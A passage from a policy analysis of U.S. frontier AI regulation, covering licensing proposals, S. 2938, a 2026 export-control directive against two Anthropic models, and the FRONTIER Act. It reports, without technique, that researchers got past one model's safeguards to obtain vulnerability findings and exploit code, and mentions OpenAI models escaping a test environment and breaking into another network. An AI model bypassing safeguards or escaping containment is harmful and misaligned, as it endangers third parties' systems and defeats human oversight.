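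| S. 2938, September 2025 | Nobody in government | Whether the developer takes part in testing | The developer may release if it has cooperated |

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Their framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), was a short outline, not a bill. It would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensing would have required them to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting.

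These conditions apply more to the company than to the model. The licence seems to have been intended to work like a doctor's, which doesn't require the state to approve each operation. A company with a good testing programme might have kept its licence even if its latest model did badly in the tests, because the framework set no limit on how dangerous a model could be. The framework also didn't specify whether a company needed the licence before training or only before release.

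In June 2023, the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The frontier bill he and Hawley introduced two years after the framework did not include a licensing requirement.

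### A permit for each release

The most detailed licensing proposal came from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit that lobbied for rules on catastrophic AI risk. In April 2024 it published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill written as a full legal text in the hope that a legislator would introduce it. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) lists the bill's main provisions, and Mowshowitz's *RTFB: On the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* (2024) goes through the bill section by section.

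The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sorted AI systems by how much concern they raised. At first, developers would have had no duties for systems trained with fewer than 10^24 operations. For larger systems, they would have had to register their training plans and test for new capabilities every month. If a system scored 80 percent on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer would have had to stop training and report it. Systems would have counted as "high-concern" if they had a capability that could pose major security risks or were at or near the frontier. These systems would have needed separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment.

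A deployment permit would have covered one version of a model and one set of users, so a company would have needed a new permit for a substantial change to either. Three randomly selected officials, with help from outside technical evaluators, would have decided each application within 60 days. The officials could have imposed conditions or asked for revisions. A company that lost could have appealed to a board within the agency and then to the courts.

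The officials would have scored each application on factors such as evidence that the model was "robustly aligned" (that it reliably did what its designers intended), plans for monitoring it and shutting it down, and the risk that it would help with bioweapons or hacking. They would also have considered the applicant's reputation. The bill let the agency set the passing score. Mowshowitz agreed with most of the bill's core ideas but disliked this part. He thought a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved, and officials could favour insiders or punish a company they disliked.

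Developers of open-weight models would have had the most trouble. The bill would have required officials to weigh the benefits of such models and not make automatic determinations, but Mowshowitz concluded that a high-concern model with open weights would fail most of the criteria, including those on monitoring and shutdown, and he thought this was the right result.

The agency would also have had a year to define "extremely high-concern" systems and thirty months to set the conditions for deploying them. It was to consider, among other things, whether there was mathematical proof that a system was aligned. Mowshowitz did not think any such system could meet these conditions with current methods, so the permit requirement would have worked as a ban until the methods improved.

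Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint", the legal term for government stopping speech before publication. Mowshowitz replied that Cato objects to nearly every such proposal, which may be true but does not address Duffield's argument. Some federal courts have treated source code as speech, so the objection is probably stronger for published weights than for a model that a company runs on its own servers and sells access to.

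Another dispute concerned the bill's emergency powers, which would have let the government suspend permits, seize weights or halt frontier development altogether. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe, the centre's executive director, accused a critic of exaggerating how long these powers would last. He wrote that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

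The draft had no congressional sponsors when the centre released it, according to *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a narrower version, which exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would have had to confirm that a model's safeguards were adequate, and a federal office would have reviewed the audit and could have demanded more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The example developer's $400 million training run would have needed permits under the 2024 draft if the model was near the frontier, but would not by itself have brought the company under the 2025 version.

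### How the Romney group's licence became a veto

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King also proposed requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, 2024). The evaluation would have considered only safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A low-risk model could have received a licence for open release. Instead of refusing a riskier model outright, officials could have licensed it only for vetted customers or limited public use.

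The group, now including Senator Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616, and introduced it on 19 December 2024. The full text in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) contains no licence. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, with the following procedure:

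1. The developer runs an evaluation that the office has designed. The evaluation measures how much the model adds to what a person could do without any covered frontier model.
2. The developer notifies the office that it wants to deploy the model and submits the results.
3. The under secretary in charge may open a review, and has to finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice.
4. If the safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks are insufficient, the under secretary may prohibit deployment, and has five days after the review to notify the developer.
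5. The developer can request a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce. Each has a 90-day limit.

This procedure differs from a licence because the U.S. Congress text uses the word "may" in the third and fourth steps. The under secretary could have ignored a notice, or found the safeguards inadequate and still allowed the release. The bill barred deployment of a model only if the under secretary had prohibited it. In their press release, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Maggie Hassan's office, the sponsors promised a "presumption of approval". The phrase isn't in the bill but describes its effect fairly well.

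The bill also did not expressly require developers to wait during a review. A company that had run the evaluation and sent its notice could apparently have launched the next day. A later prohibition would probably have required the company to cut off its customers, but could not have recalled published weights. The secretary of commerce could have required a wait, since the bill allowed regulations on timing.

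The sponsors compared the review to reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks. One difference is that the government can unwind a purchase.

MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the bill as protection against both misuse and misalignment. The claim about misalignment is doubtful, because the office could not have required tests for anything beyond the five listed risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) had raised this problem and asked the senators to cover systems that humans might fail to control even when users meant well. The December bill provided for a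 study of unforeseen risks but did not let the office block a model because of them.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) also supported the bill, although it had wanted permits. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, Green-Lowe called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier systems.

The senators introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had almost no chance of passing. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists no action on the bill after its introduction. Romney, who was about to leave the Senate, described the bill as a starting point for discussion.

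### The case for and against licensing

The best argument for a licence is that somebody who does not profit from the launch decides whether it goes ahead. Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that companies could legally release any model, however dangerous, and that it was unreasonable to rely on every developer always being responsible. A licence also puts the burden of proof on the developer. If its cyber tests were inconclusive, the example developer could launch under any of the state laws, but under a licensing regime it would have to convince an official first. This matters most for open-weight releases, because nobody can reverse them.

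None of the licensing proposals gave officials a clear way to tell an acceptable model from an unacceptable one. The 2023 framework listed programmes, the model bill listed scoring factors, and the Romney framework called for "sufficient safeguards". Without a clear standard, officials have a reason to refuse or delay approval, because they would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a useful product. Supporters could reply that an agency can update its criteria as testing improves, while Congress can't easily amend a statute every few months. Mowshowitz accepted broad discretion for roughly this reason, though he wanted more hard requirements in the text.

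Review delays have become a bigger problem since these proposals appeared. *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (R&D World, 2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases at about 170 days in 2023 and 49 days in 2026. A 90-day wait would be nearly twice the 2026 gap, so a company would often have its next model ready before the agency had cleared the last one. An agency could shorten the wait by starting its review during training and approving minor updates quickly. The Center for AI Policy's draft included a fast-track form of under two pages, but it was for specialised products such as weather forecasting and fraud detection, not the models most likely to need a long review.

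Critics of licensing also worry about industry capture, where an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. The 2023 framework called for strong conflict-of-interest rules, and the model bill specified some. Senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier company in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. These rules would reduce the risk of capture but exclude many of the people best able to judge a frontier model. Large companies would also keep an advantage because they can afford a permanent staff to handle applications, though exemptions for smaller developers would help.

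Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed private certification instead of federal licensing. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Developers would not all have to wait for approval from one federal agency. However, a developer could decline to join and still release an unusually dangerous model, which a licence is meant to prevent.

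A Trump administration executive order of June 2026 explicitly prohibits mandatory licences or permits for AI models, according to K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), but an executive order cannot stop Congress from creating them.

### S. 2938, clause by clause

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The Act's stated purpose was to give Congress the evidence it would need for federal oversight.

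The U.S. Senate text covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and sets no minimum cost or revenue. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" such a system. A graduate student who fine-tuned a large open-weight model and posted the result online might therefore need to join the programme, however little the work cost. SB 1047's final text had a $10 million floor to protect such people.

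The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme. The programme would offer classified tests of how likely a system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", with expert teams attacking the system as sophisticated criminals or spies might. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations.

An adverse incident could be a threat to infrastructure, a foreign adversary using an AI system as a weapon, a system deceiving its operators, or a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or labour markets. It could also be a "loss-of-control scenario", which includes any system behaving contrary to its instructions. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked for three. This breadth would be a serious flaw if the law barred models for failing, but here it mostly affects what the department studies.

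The department could ask a developer for code, training data, weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its design and training. The duties to take part and to supply this material apply whether or not the developer plans to release the model, and a company taking steps to start a training run counts as a developer. The ban on deployment applies to anyone who has not met these duties.

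The plan due to Congress within 360 days would have to include recommendations on certification and licensing and propose ways to monitor AI hardware. The senators' 2023 framework had proposed a licence, but here the department would only advise on licensing. The department would update the plan every year. It would also develop options, including nationalisation, for handling artificial superintelligence (roughly, AI that can match or exceed humans at most tasks, act on its own for long periods and potentially evade human control).

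The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban on deployment has no end date. If the programme closed, developers could not take part in it, and a literal reading of the bill could bar everyone from releasing a covered model. The same problem arises in the first 90 days, before the programme exists. A court would probably decide that developers have no duty to join a programme that isn't running, but the bill should have said so.

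### Whether a model has to pass

The bill sets no pass mark for the evaluation, so a model does not have to pass it. Nor does the bill give anyone the power to grant or refuse clearance. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) nevertheless reported that the bill would block a model until it met "required safety criteria", and described the fines as applying to products operating without government clearance.

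The secretary might still be able to delay a release. The bill does not define "participate", so the department could argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are over. The department could also keep requesting more material, and a developer could not lawfully deploy until it supplied everything requested. The bill sets no deadline for the department and provides no appeal. Neither power would clearly let the secretary reject a model because of its test results.

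### Support and objections

Hawley said the bill would guarantee "common-sense testing" and leave Congress and the public better informed about the risks. That is a good argument for a testing programme, because Newsom's working group had complained of a shortage of evidence, and most of what existed came from the companies. A federal programme could test many companies' models in the same way before Congress chose a standard. But in the meantime, a company could legally release a model that the department had found dangerous.

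The most serious objection is that the weights could be stolen. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and a department holding several companies' best models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The bill has no rules on how the department should store weights, how many copies it may make, or when it should delete them. The Romney group's bill at least required procedures for protecting sensitive information, and had developers run the main evaluation themselves.

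The department oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets, which the Romney framework mentioned as a reason to consider it for the job. The secretary could test a model on the developer's own computers, since the bill says only that the requested material "may include" weights. A simple amendment could make such testing the normal practice.

The department also has computing expertise, which eases some doubts about its capacity. However, it has much less experience with labour markets and civil liberties, and 90 days is a short time to recruit people who can test frontier models. S. 2938 provides no money or special hiring powers, whereas the Romney group's bill authorised $50 million and let its office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules.

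Delay should be a smaller problem under S. 2938 than under a licence, since a cooperative developer can apparently release its model while testing continues. But the Romney group's bill limited reviews to 90 days, so S. 2938 protects developers less from a slow agency, even though it gives the agency less power.

Regulatory capture is also less of a danger when an agency can't approve or refuse anything. Companies would still have a reason to influence the plan for permanent oversight, and the department would depend on them for much of its evidence. S. 2938 has none of the conflict-of-interest rules in its sponsors' 2023 framework. The independent assessments might help, but the department must arrange them only where feasible.

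The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day it was introduced. The bill was still a proposal in the copy that AGORA collected on 4 February 2026. Later in 2026 the committee planned to consider frontier AI legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, but by then senators had several newer proposals to choose from.

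### The example developer under S. 2938

The example developer's model used three times the threshold compute, so the company would have to join the programme. If the department asked for the weights and the records of the inconclusive cyber tests and the company refused, it would be barred from releasing the model and would face daily fines even if it kept the model in-house.

If the company hands everything over, it can apparently launch the model without waiting for the department's own tests. If the department later found in those tests that the model could shut down a power grid unaided, it would include the finding in its report to the company and could use it in the plan for Congress. The company could still sell the model, and the bill would not require it to tell customers about the finding.

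## The June 2026 federal order that cut off two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it cut off everyone. The department had no frontier AI statute to use, so it relied on export controls, which normally govern transfers of sensitive goods and technology to other countries.

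### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the cutoff, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He had refused to sign a stronger draft on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days of access to a model before release. The signed order cut this to 30, according to TechTarget (2026).

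The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, although JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and other reports place them before public release. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone design a pathogen would not make a model covered.

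A developer could also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified this as a possible gap and suggested that Congress consider whether to require testing before release.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This only prevents officials from using that section to create a licensing scheme, which is narrower than the ban on licensing that some lawyers have described. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the order did not affect the Commerce Department's export powers.

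### Why Anthropic cut off every customer

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had extra safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block risky requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive security work. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 beforehand, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

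Amazon researchers then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and contacted Anthropic.

The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and weaker models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much smaller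 Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply. He cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries would use the models, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he gave no specific details.

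The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore disabled both models for all customers that night, although the directive did not forbid Americans from using them.

Officials and anonymous sources gave other reasons for the directive. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relayed a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos 5. These reasons could all be true, but they call for different remedies, since Anthropic could improve a classifier but not the government's own security.

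The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the organisations on an approved list, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

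By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before broad release. These changes fit the jailbreak explanation better than the others, since no one had announced that the government had finished securing its systems.

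### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. The department often sends such letters to chip companies about sales to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

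Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, identified three things the government might be treating as the export. The choice among them affects how many people a licence requirement can reach.

| What counts as the export | Who would need to be covered by a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
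| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who obtain those outputs | The directive did not single out any outputs |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | The department had long treated remote use of software as outside export law |

The weights are the easiest case for export control, because someone who has them can run the model without Anthropic. But a control on the weights would not have affected the public. The argument for controlling outputs is also plausible, since export regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. That definition might include a working exploit, but the directive also covered outputs that fall outside it, such as a soup recipe.

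The directive therefore depended on treating any use of the model as an export, which is the hardest position to defend. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. For an export to a foreigner inside the United States, the regulations require a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the answer receives neither.

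The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. The essay answers that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving someone the program as a release of its source code. The analogy is good, but copying a model through its answers may be more practical than reconstructing source code. Even so, the risk would better justify limits on bulk use than a ban on every foreign user.

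The military-intelligence rule also applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the directive covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement.

In January, months before the directive, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Critics treat this as evidence that the department lacked that power. It is some evidence, but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing law.

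Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June after its staff in Canada lost access. The company argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the department's authority, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. No ruling on the department's authority is known, so it could rely on the same legal theory again.

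### Whether the government had created a licensing system

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government's testing framework is voluntary "in name only". It bases this on a series of events, including the directive. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the executive order required, but did not publish it.

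The administration says that officials responded to a particular danger and that the framework remains voluntary. At a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said the directive rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did that evaluation. Anthropic says researchers from the same centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government should explain why it needed to act so quickly, though good safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

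Kessler also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary process. This is the best evidence for the centre's claim, because an official responsible for export controls publicly linked them to participation. It is hard to call a process fully voluntary if declining may lead to a ban on foreign customers.

But "licensing" overstates what the law required. OpenAI had no known legal duty to get approval for GPT-5.6, and it could have launched the model and risked a directive. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when the department intervened, so the directive worked more like a power to stop a model's distribution than a requirement to get permission first. The directive did require Anthropic to get a licence, but only for foreign users of two models. The broader claim of licensing rests on two companies' experiences over a few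 weeks, and OpenAI described its limited launch as a short-term step.

In some ways this arrangement is worse for a company than the licensing bills of 2023 and 2024. The Center for AI Policy's model bill gave applicants a scoring system, a deadline and an appeal. Anthropic had none of these, and its cooperation with testing before the launch did not protect it.

The example developer could offer its model to the government or launch without doing so. If it launched and then received a similar directive, it would lose its foreign customers, and perhaps all its customers if it could not check nationality. An open-weight release might fall outside the directive, because export rules exempt software that its developer has already made widely available.

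The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries mainly about abuse, such as a president favouring a company in which his family has invested. The government's history with Anthropic made this worry more credible. In February, after Anthropic sought limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon announced that it would label the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge found in August that one of the resulting designations violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, but an appeals court upheld another in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Neither decision shows that retaliation motivated the June directive.

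### What members of Congress asked for

Many members of Congress first wanted to know what had happened. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said three days after the directive that nobody had briefed him on the details. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order* (2026) reports that Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, supported treating advanced cyber capabilities as a security issue but worried about cutting off American companies and allies. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that political appointees were making the decisions instead of experts.

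Some members of Congress concluded that the government should review models before release. Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026), a copy of a Politico report, quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, as saying the episode showed the importance of mandatory reviews and that he would support a bill requiring them. Senator Mark Warner asked why companies could release such models without testing. His question was reasonable as one about the law, but Fable 5 was a poor example because the government had helped test it. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, thought the events could "conceivably" lead to legislation on reviewing new models.

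Others focused on limiting the executive's discretion. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, what Anthropic had to do to regain access, and whether the department had followed the 2018 act's process of interagency review and public notice. Kessler later told the House hearing that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one. His answer covers the military-intelligence rule but does not clearly cover the department's separate claim under the 2018 act.

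Five Democratic senators, including Warner, wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for public standards, the legal basis for any restriction, and a way for companies to present evidence and appeal (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They argued that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that a Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the directive. The timing suggests a link, but a share price can rise for many reasons. The senators also called for a statutory framework, which could both require reviews and limit officials' discretion. Anthropic had taken a similar position on the night of the directive, when it said in a statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

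The directive clearly influenced what these members said and asked for, because they referred to it. Its influence on later bills is harder to establish. Before the directive, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had already proposed a federal AI framework that did not include mandatory review. Trahan later cited the directive as a reason for Congress to act, but that does not show that it changed her proposal. The FRONTIER Act reached the House on 23 July, six weeks after the directive, but also shortly after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network. A sponsor could have been responding to either event, or finishing a bill planned before both.

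## The FRONTIER Act and rival drafts: power to stop a model

Commerce Secretary Lutnick had to rely on export law to cut off Anthropic's models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would let the secretary of commerce suspend any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", subject to time limits and eventual court review. It would also require private bodies to assess the largest developers, but a bad assessment would not by itself keep a model off the market.

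### From the June draft to the bill

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists workforce development, AI literacy and international standards among its subjects. Its frontier rules would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing Commerce Department office, would have had $300 million in funding to oversee developers.

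In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), of the think tank the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety. But Bullock thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would displace so much state law.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the frontier rules and gives most of the oversight to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It has no expiry date, but it authorises no specific sum for the under secretary's work. In the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), one sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited that week's news that an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment. Another, Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill imperfect and only a first step.

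### Three tiers of developer

The bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliated companies. A developer must pass both thresholds to enter a higher tier, where the duties of the lower tiers still apply.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents |
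| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed body to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

A start-up with almost no sales would stay in the bottom tier even if it had spent $5 billion on training. This spares new companies some paperwork, but the danger of a model does not depend on its developer's sales. The emergency power would apply to all three tiers.

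### Reports and yearly audits

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. As in California's SB 53, the report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions and the results of risk assessments. The bill requires every frontier developer to report those results, but only for assessments made under a safety framework. Only the upper two tiers must have a framework, so a company in the bottom tier might have nothing to report about catastrophic risk.

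A developer can delay publishing the report if it releases a model confidentially for security reasons, for instance to a few partners who use it to test their own networks. It must still send the report to the under secretary by the time those partners get access.

The framework rules could be stronger than California's, because the under secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements and could presumably reject vague frameworks.

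Each year, an auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

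### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation, called a verifier here, would also judge whether a top-tier developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. A company that followed a weak framework could pass the compliance audit but fail this assessment. The assessment would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

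A verifier needs a licence from the under secretary. To get one, it has to prove its independence from the industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. After that, the process runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at least every six months, listing any weaknesses and the corrective actions it thinks necessary.
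2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do about them.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. The developer sends the under secretary a summary, including that opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report. It must also publish a redacted copy of the original report.

Six months is a long time between reports when leading companies release models every few weeks. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring a supplemental report within seven days if the verifier decides an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The under secretary can also order an assessment at any time, for example after a substantial change to a model.

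Developers choose their verifiers, so a verifier might go easy on a client. The bill's main deterrent is to require the under secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. A verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

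Victims of a disaster would have little chance of holding a verifier liable. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. That protection may be necessary for anyone to take the job, since a single error could otherwise bankrupt a small testing company. But it leaves the licence as almost the only check on careless work.

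A developer would also not need a verifier until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first one with capacity to take on a client. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days, the requirement would start about eighteen months after enactment at the earliest.

### Whether a bad report blocks release

Neither the annual audit nor the verifier's assessment blocks a release. The House text lets the government penalise a very large developer for failing to hire a verifier, denying the verifier access or not responding to its report. It contains no penalty for releasing a model after an adverse opinion or for declining to make the recommended changes. The developer would have to send the adverse opinion to the under secretary and could then release the model.

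The under secretary might be able to change this by regulation. The licensing rules must include "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which could mean that a developer must sometimes carry out a verifier's recommendations. But the phrase appears among rules for verifiers, so it may refer to corrective action that verifiers must take.

The minimum requirements for frameworks offer a second route. Every framework must explain how the company decides whether to deploy a model, and the company must comply with its framework. The under secretary could try to require each company to promise in its framework to withhold any model that the company's verifier found inadequate. Breaking that promise would be unlawful, much as it would be under a developer determination. A court might decide that this went too far, since the sponsors describe the rulemaking power as "narrow"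 in the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

A bad assessment is more likely to affect a model indirectly. Customers and insurers would read the published version, and the government would know which models to watch. A verifier must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours if it decides that a model lacks acceptable safeguards in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

### The emergency order, step by step

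The secretary can issue an order without a referral. The bill allows orders against the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, so the secretary could act before launch or even during training. An order can cover the whole model or only certain users, uses or features. The secretary must consult the under secretary but can overrule them.

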